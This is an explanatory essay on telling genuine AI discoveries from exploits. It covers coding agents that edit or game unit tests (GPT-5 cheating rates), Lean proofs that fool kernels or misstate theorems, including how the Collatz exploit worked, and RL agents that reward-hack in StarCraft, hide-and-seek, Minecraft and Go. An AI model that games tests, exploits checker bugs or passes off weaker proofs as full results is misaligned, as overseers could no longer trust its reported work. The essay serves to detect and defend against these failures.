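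Small changes to the set-up greatly affected how often the agents cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting it hand the problem to a human reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped the agents from editing the tests, but it did not prevent the tricks inside the program.

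These models are about a year old, and the newest ones exploit less, but the design remains useful to anyone running a search. A tester can plant one wrong test in a copy of the visible suite and see whether any output passes it. A separate run is best for this, because the faulty *EvilGenie* problems suggest that an impossible test may provoke exploits that would not otherwise have occurred. A pass shows that this agent will exploit tests in this set-up, but not that a particular output from the real run is an exploit.

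### Tests that combine features

SpecBench measures the gap between the pass rates on its visible tests, which check features one at a time, and its held-out tests, which combine those features. The tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

In a typical failure, an agent builds a database with separate code for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, but these features don't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped them by department, the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had added. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare and failures to combine features were far more common. The database doesn't work, so someone deciding whether to use it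 doesn't need to decide whether it is an exploit.

Larger programs have more combinations of features to get wrong. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Showing the agent some tests that combine features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the C compiler's by 25 points.

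### Tests that reject correct programs

Every method so far can also make the opposite error and fail a correct program because the test is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often this can happen even after careful checking. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports, each with tests that the official fix passes. Three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

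For the new audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of the official fix that a correct solution does not need. One test file imported a function named "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so the tests crashed on working solutions that gave the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked behaviour that the task never mentioned. One official fix had resolved three bugs, but the task described only the third.

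OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if none of the other 362 problems were faulty, the share would be about 16%.

Unfair tests can also make a pass suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The test for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the Django web framework had added such a parameter around version 4.1, evidently learned from the official change in its training data. Because the description didn't determine the answer, passing was evidence of memory more than of skill, much as passing an ImpossibleBench test is evidence of an exploit.

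When a promising program fails a held-out test, a judge can check whether a competent person could have worked out the expected answer from the task description. If not, the failure is evidence that the test is flawed.

### Would the maintainer merge it?

Cognition, which makes coding agents, tries to reduce both errors at once with FrontierCode. This benchmark grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it (accept it into the project). *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, such as correct behaviour or not touching unrelated files, and less serious quality issues. A change that fails any blocker scores zero.

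Several of FrontierCode's checks would be useful outside the benchmark. It runs tests written by the agent on the original, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes both before and after the fix has not detected the bug. For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model adapts the reference tests to details such as the candidate's function names. This would have kept the tests from wrongly rejecting the solutions that OpenAI found crashing on "get_annotation", but a model that can edit the tests may also remove a real failure.

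Before a task goes into FrontierCode, its author tests the grading in two ways. The author first looks for a wrong solution that passes, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a correct solution unlike the official one and confirms that it passes. GenProg's evaluators would have failed the first check, and many SWE-bench Verified tests would have failed the second. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions at a rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends.

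The standard is hard to meet. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on the new version, the highest in the company's comparison.

Some of those low scores depend on judgments that nobody could make by testing a program's behaviour. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way. The maintainer's criteria block the change because if someone later alters where the function sends its output, the lines of a single warning will go to different places.

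It is debatable whether this caught a bad solution or rejected a good one. The task required the function to be used in every warning, and Opus 4.8 did that. By OpenAI's standard, the criterion looks narrow because it rejects a working program over an implementation detail. But like the tokamak engineers' limit on mechanical strain, it is an unstated constraint with a protective purpose. The maintainer will have to work with the code, and an experienced contributor would probably have known what was wanted.

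## Checking a machine-made proof

A mathematical proof covers every case, while tests cover only the inputs someone tries. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. In 2026 Lean, a widely used formal language, accepted two proofs that people had made with AI. July's supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was an exploit, but November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a discovery.

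### What Lean checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A user writes a formal statement, a mathematical claim in Lean's notation, and then a proof of it. Most people don't write out every step but instead call tactics, small programs that search for the steps and assemble a complete proof. A program called the kernel then checks the result. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". It doesn't matter how a proof was produced, as long as the kernel is right to accept it.

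To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel unfolds the definition of addition, reduces both sides to 4, and accepts the proof. Longer proofs combine such computations with rules of inference and with theorems the kernel has already accepted.

Lean proofs can use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and the third makes related objects equal when a proof groups them into classes. An author can add other axioms, including false ones. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean records this as an axiom too. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so additions to the standard three are easy to find.

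Lean also has a proposition called False, which should have no proof. In logic, every statement follows from a proof of False, so a single bug that makes the kernel accept such a proof makes it possible to "prove" anything.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

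On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix one hour later and released a repaired version of Lean the same day.

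The bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of object defined by listing the ways to build one. A nested type uses another type in its definition, as when a tree is defined as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel processes such a definition by generating an auxiliary one, in which the list of trees becomes a separate type. Some types have "phantom" parameters, which their definitions never use. These parameters dropped out of the auxiliary definition, so the kernel never checked them. The disproof put a meaningless expression in place of such a parameter and used it to derive False.

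Typing the same definition in the usual way would produce an error, because Lean's front end checks the parameters first. Kumar's code used metaprogramming (code that operates on Lean itself) to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

The trick had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture and would have proved the conjecture just as easily. Reviewers can test a suspicious proof as Gopinathan did, by isolating its strangest part and checking whether that part also proves False.

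The disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did check the phantom parameters, but an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that extract one component of a structure let the meaningless expression through. Bailey's project had fixed the bug a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

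De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs in two programs. An honest mistake would hardly ever trigger both bugs, but an optimizer can search for a proof that does, even though the bugs have separate origins.

Kumar knew that the disproof he published was not genuine. He was launching a company that uses a different checker, one with its own proof of correctness. Both Claude and the people who reviewed the disproof could see that it was a cheat. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

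Models have nevertheless found weaknesses outside the kernel. In 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, were invalid. These proofs called a tactic that sometimes failed and filled the gap with "sorry" without warning. Jason Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, calls this reward hacking and stresses that it doesn't require a devious plan, because a model in training can hit such a bug by chance. In the discussion that Rute (2025) opened in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss points out that a simple precaution, listing the axioms the proofs used, would have exposed the invalid ones.

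### A true theorem that looks false

A proof can also mislead people when the kernel works correctly. Rute gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0 and proves it by computing both sides. The kernel checks 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, and accepts it. The file builds without errors, needs no extra axioms, and passes lean4checker, a tool that runs a project's stored proofs through the kernel again. Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

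The same trick can appear to settle famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the plus sign is redefined to mean multiplication, the formal statement says that every even number above 2 is the product of two primes. That is true for 4 and 6 but not for 8, so a few lines of Lean would disprove it. A quick test such as 2 + 2 = 4 might not reveal the change, because 2 × 2 is also 4.

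Honest authors make mistakes in their statements too. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The statement says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and a search that may either prove or disprove it will return three zeros as a counterexample.

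Mistakes that make a statement too strong usually come to light in this way, but those that make it too weak are more dangerous because the proof succeeds. In the extreme case, a theorem's conditions contradict each other, for example by requiring both n ≥ 3 and n < 3. Because no number satisfies both, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. A statement's name is also unreliable evidence of what it means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

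### Separating the challenge from the solution

Rute proposed an official tool that would compare a finished proof with a reference statement written by someone else. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, later built one called *Comparator*. According to its documentation, someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement with "sorry" as its proof. The solver then submits a solution file containing the same theorem, a real proof, and any extra definitions the proof needs.

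Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, since building a Lean file can run any code its author put there. It exports the results as plain data, which can't run anything. It then compares the two statements and every definition they rely on, directly or indirectly. Finally, it checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel, and through other checkers if the user wants.

In the 1 + 0 = 0 example, the plus sign means addition in the challenge but multiplication in the solution. The two statements look the same on screen, but Comparator compares the underlying definitions and rejects the solution. This check is reliable only if the user has not already built the solution outside the sandbox, because its code could have altered the challenge file unnoticed.

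Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves something for the solver to define. Suppose the challenge asks for a proposition A and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if A does. Its author wants A to be "true" or "false", but a solver can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Lean's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, on every solution of this kind.

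The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* ranks these checks by strength. It recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Comparator still depends on its kernels. The same reference's release note for the July fix, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), says that the Collatz bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

| Fault | What it gets past | What exposes it |
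|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" in a supporting theorem | The tick beside the main theorem in the editor | The list of axioms |
| Plus redefined as times | The build, the list of axioms and lean4checker | Comparator |
| The Collatz exploit | Comparator, with the kernels of the time | Repaired kernels, or reading the code |
| An answer that restates the question | Comparator | Reading the answer |
| A challenge that states the wrong theorem | Comparator, with any number of kernels | Reading the challenge |

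### Four questions about the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months, so confidence in the proof had to come from the checking.

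Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one by an AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through them one by one, and on November 21 certified the proof as correct.

The first question is whether the formal statement is right. Alpöge did not have to write one, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation it says that for every complex number s,

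if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Here ζ is the zeta function, and Re(s) is the real part of s. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis excludes. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) starts at −2. If they started at 1, the formula would miss the zero at −2 and the statement would be false. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

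Most research theorems are harder to read than this. According to the Xena Project, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

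This argument is reasonable for some definitions but not all. If the library defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so no proof could succeed. But if the library's definition of "simple group" were too narrow, the theorem would cover fewer groups and could still be true.

In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) suggests testing definitions by proving small theorems that only a correct definition would satisfy. For instance, a definition of "prime" should make 2, 3 and 5 prime but not 1 or 4.

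Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled with no errors. He ran his checks with Claude Code, so it helps that dozens of other people also compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file.

Compiling a proof this large can take more memory than a reviewer's computer has. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

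The third question is whether the code proves the statement from the first question. The community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. This rules out a version of the plus-sign trick in which someone alters the library's definition of the zeta function.

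Three checkers accepted the proof as valid, and it uses only the three standard axioms. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes of plain data. nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. lean4lean accepted every module, though five exceeded its default computation limit and had to be rerun with a higher one.

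Older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, returned no verdict because they didn't support one of the types in the proof. This was not a rejection, and newer versions handled the type. When Sutherland posted these results on the evening of November 20, Lean's official kernel had replayed every module but was still checking the exported file. By the next day it had accepted the file too.

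De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche and a proof of its consistency under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which it is all true. False isn't true in any structure, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it, provided that set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. A fault in Lean's compiler could make the program run differently. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a program in Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that con-ron follows the same algorithm.

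This checking is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and con-leche now checks proofs that the official kernel accepts. But this could have let a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis through only if con-leche's proof had accidentally relied on a kernel bug, and the Riemann proof had then exploited a bug in con-leche and matching bugs in the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and the other checkers. The Collatz exploit needed only two bugs, and the developers had fixed both of them months earlier.

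### Proofs of less than the claim

A formal proof is more likely to fail Buzzard's first question than his last. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state or prove the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The claimed proof covers every dimension, residue field and characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean code, however, is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a weaker result. Comparator would not reveal the difference, because the challenge file also states only the corollary.

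The Lean code proves only the corollary, and OpenAI never said that it proved the whole conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. But a reader who learns only that the paper "comes with Lean code" may think the full conjecture is as certain as the corollary. The rest of the proof is a written argument, which people or models have to assess. Three of the papers without Lean code have already had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a kernel catches.

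Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a much smaller audit that found the same pattern. A website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. A judge with little time should therefore compare the formal statement with the prose claim and look for cases that only the prose claim covers.

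### The hunt for kernel bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found with AI in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found another with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for it six days before a Lean bug report made the Collatz bug public. Hulin's bug could be exploited only by malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

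The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. All three needed deliberately constructed input.

The first bug involved the kernel's stored results. If the kernel had confirmed that A equals B and that B equals C, it treated A and C as equal without comparing them. A direct comparison can miss that two expressions are equal, so the kernel's result for A and C depended on earlier comparisons. A crafted input used this inconsistency to derive False. The second bug was a missing check that an expression was a proposition. The third was in the software that runs Lean programs, which counts the references to each object in memory. Pushing a count past its maximum made it wrap around, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn the resulting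 corruption into a proof of False.

These bugs bear on a dispute about independent checkers. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't start either. He wrote this two days after the Collatz bug report, when nanoda's failure was recent. nanoda did better on Selsam's bugs. It catches both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the first bug, though it accepted the false proof based on the second. The third doesn't affect it because it doesn't run on Lean's software.

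Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Breitner counts 36 in a public collection, and Lean now has a "paranoid" mode that checks a proof with several kernels, including the two verified ones. De Moura warns that the current approach to external checking won't scale to the largest planned projects, some of which would exceed a billion lines.

Two specialists in formal methods have a public bet of $256 on whether such defences will hold. One wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and it still takes 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. The flaw can be a subtle bug or a subtly wrong statement.

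The bettor who expects this to happen argues that companies have strong incentives to train models on Lean proofs, and that this training reliably produces models that cheat. The other bettor also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts will notice quickly. Exploits tend to need conspicuous code, and they break easily. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary Lean source produces an error. Experts can also examine the exported proof as plain data, which avoids any code that might mislead them.

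The sceptic has the better case for short proofs, but 48 hours is not much time to check a long one. The community needed about a day to check the Riemann proof with existing tools, and if an exploit had fooled all of those tools, someone would have had to find it in 17 million lines. The bet also counts misstated theorems, which the sceptic admits considering only lightly and which no additional kernel can catch.

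### Meaning and importance

Mathematicians may learn very little even from a valid proof of the right statement. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same job, compiled the code, ran the standard checks, and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The formalization was a remarkable feat, but number theorists were already convinced that the theorem was true, and the formal proof followed the published one.

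The Riemann proof settled a question that had been open since 1859, but a kernel check doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas. Mathematicians will need those explanations to judge whether the ideas can solve other problems.

Kernels also can't determine which theorems are worth having. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the prospect of formalizing the whole subject with AI, but warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. The Fermat project is a small example of the surplus machines can generate. Its agents proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof used 29,500.

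## Testing a strategy by changing the conditions

A proof checker can rarely verify a winning strategy in a game, but a judge can test one by changing one condition, running the agent again, and seeing whether it keeps its advantage. The judge can change something that should not matter to the intended goal, such as the opponent, or close a loophole they suspect the agent is using.

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was learning to play Pokémon Red and earned a reward for each screen unlike those it had already seen. Its developer hoped the reward would make it explore, but it stayed in the starting town, next to some animated water and flowers. He suspected that the animations were making screens count as new, so he raised the threshold for novelty. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map.

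A judge can test a trained agent by running it unchanged under new conditions. Training under those conditions, as in the test on the Motif agent that hallucinated the Oracle, shows what the search finds once the gap is gone, but not what the original agent could do.

### Shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible, but by default agents earn rewards for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning. Some enemies have shields that absorb damage and slowly recover. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recover, and damage them again.

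Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing it immediately earns 150 points plus any bonus. Stripping the shield ten times, retreating each time until it recovers, earns 500 points and leaves the enemy alive, so the agent can continue.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has an example of this during training. Its agents controlled three units that shoot from a distance against five that fight at close range. After a little training, the agents won almost every battle. Later, their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

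The benchmark also offers a simpler reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives no credit for shield damage itself. But Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalls that agents trained without the damage rewards found a different exploit. They moved their units outside the area where they could control them, and StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over and fought for them. The team then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened.

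Dharna and colleagues say this happened after a patch for the shield exploit, but Foerster places it in the first experiments without the damage rewards, so the order of events is unclear. Either way, correcting the reward did not ensure that agents learned to fight. The new exploit even raised the win rate, the benchmark's measure of success, and the researchers found it only by looking at what the agents did.

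### Surfing on boxes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

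The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. The hiders then moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there. The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. But after 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter.

This "surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was not on the ground. If it was gripping the box beneath it, the box moved too. Baker and colleagues describe surfing as an unwanted behaviour that exploits inaccuracies in the environment.

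Surfing worked across games with different random layouts and numbers of boxes, but the physics never changed. A better test would change the physics so that each agent pushes against whatever it is standing on, as a person's feet do. An agent on a box would then push the box backwards as hard as its grip pulled it forwards, so it wouldn't move. Chasing, building shelters and using ramps should still work after this change.

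The hiders' response to surfing is harder to classify. They learned to lock every box before building a shelter, which is a sensible defence and uses no bug. If the physics were repaired, though, locking every box would waste time they could use to build the shelter. A legitimate strategy can therefore look worse after a repair because it was a response to the other team's exploit, so a fair comparison requires training both teams again.

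### Items the agent never crafted

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a model that learned to play Minecraft by imitating people in about 70,000 hours of online video. OpenAI's researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires making a long series of simpler items first. Each item earned a reward, from 1 for a crafting table to 8 for the diamond pickaxe.

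According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found a glitch. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without using up any materials. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

The natural test is to make the agent use what it has made. A phantom crafting table can't produce a wooden pickaxe, so an agent that relies on the glitch soon gets stuck. The task already contained this test because later rewards depended on working tools.

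A version of the model that first received extra training on the opening minutes of human games did not get stuck on the glitch. It obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The diamond figure is more reassuring than the iron pickaxe figure, because mining a diamond takes a working iron pickaxe.

It is unclear how much the glitch harmed the original version. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspected it was the main reason that version failed to learn even the steps leading to a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that the same version got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, and attributes its later failure to almost never trying to smelt iron. The two accounts may concern different training runs.

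### Beating KataGo without playing well

In these three cases, the agents exploited a reward function or a simulator. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program to exploit an opponent, KataGo, the Go program that later rated AlphaGo's Move 37 favorably.

KataGo had trained by playing against itself, but the attacking program, or adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not see its weights. The adversary first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

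The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game. KataGo lost because a few of the adversary's stray stones deprived it of territory under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

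Repeating the attack on the patched KataGo produced a different exploit. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

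Training this "cyclic" adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, aLevel of search at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

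### Changing the opponent

Go players often express strength as a single number, such as an Elo rating. A player who wins a fraction p of games against an opponent should be rated higher by

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.973, the rating difference is about 620 points. If the adversary were 620 points stronger than a superhuman program, amateurs would have no chance against it, but they do beat it. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary. The pattern distinguishes an attack on one player's weakness from a better way of playing Go.

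All of the adversary's wins were legal, and whether they count as a discovery depends on the goal. The ring is an excellent discovery if the goal is to find KataGo's weaknesses. In a search for strong Go players, the adversary is an exploit because it does well only against opponents with a particular weakness.

The choice of new opponent matters because other Go programs have the same blind spot. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Those win rates are low, but remarkable for a program that amateurs can beat. A Go expert on the team then studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the attack against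 several more programs.

A judge who tested the expert's version only against leading Go programs would therefore conclude that it was a very strong strategy. The judge would need to test it against a different kind of opponent, even a much weaker one, to see that it isn't. The StarCraft benchmark's built-in opponent creates a similar problem. *AVA* (2025) reports that this opponent attacks only the place where its enemies start and stops if they move out of range. Agents can learn to beat it without learning much about StarCraft.

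### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing a ring.

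Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to resist. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. New or retrained adversaries beat all three defences.

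| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result helps narrow down the cause of the weakness. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had suspected that it came from the convolutional networks these programs use, which process the board in small patches. If so, training against one form of the attack would just move the weakness elsewhere, "like squeezing a balloon". The weakness did keep moving, but the transformer, which has no convolutions, has it too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only equally strong copies of itself may never need to learn about rings.

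Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, as KataGo's developer also notes in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work. One, the "gift" attack, was entirely new. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when it searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper searches.

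The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary from those rounds. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Replaying an old exploit is therefore a weak test of a repair. A new search against the repaired system is much more informative, and here it often took fairly little computing power.

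### From simulator to hardware

Robots often learn in simulation, where falling over does no damage. Running the learned strategy on a real robot changes many conditions at once, including any created by bugs in the simulator's physics.

A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned to imitate a game. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside such an imitation of the shooting game Doom. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting and made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving that way has no such effect in the real game, so the strategy would fail there.

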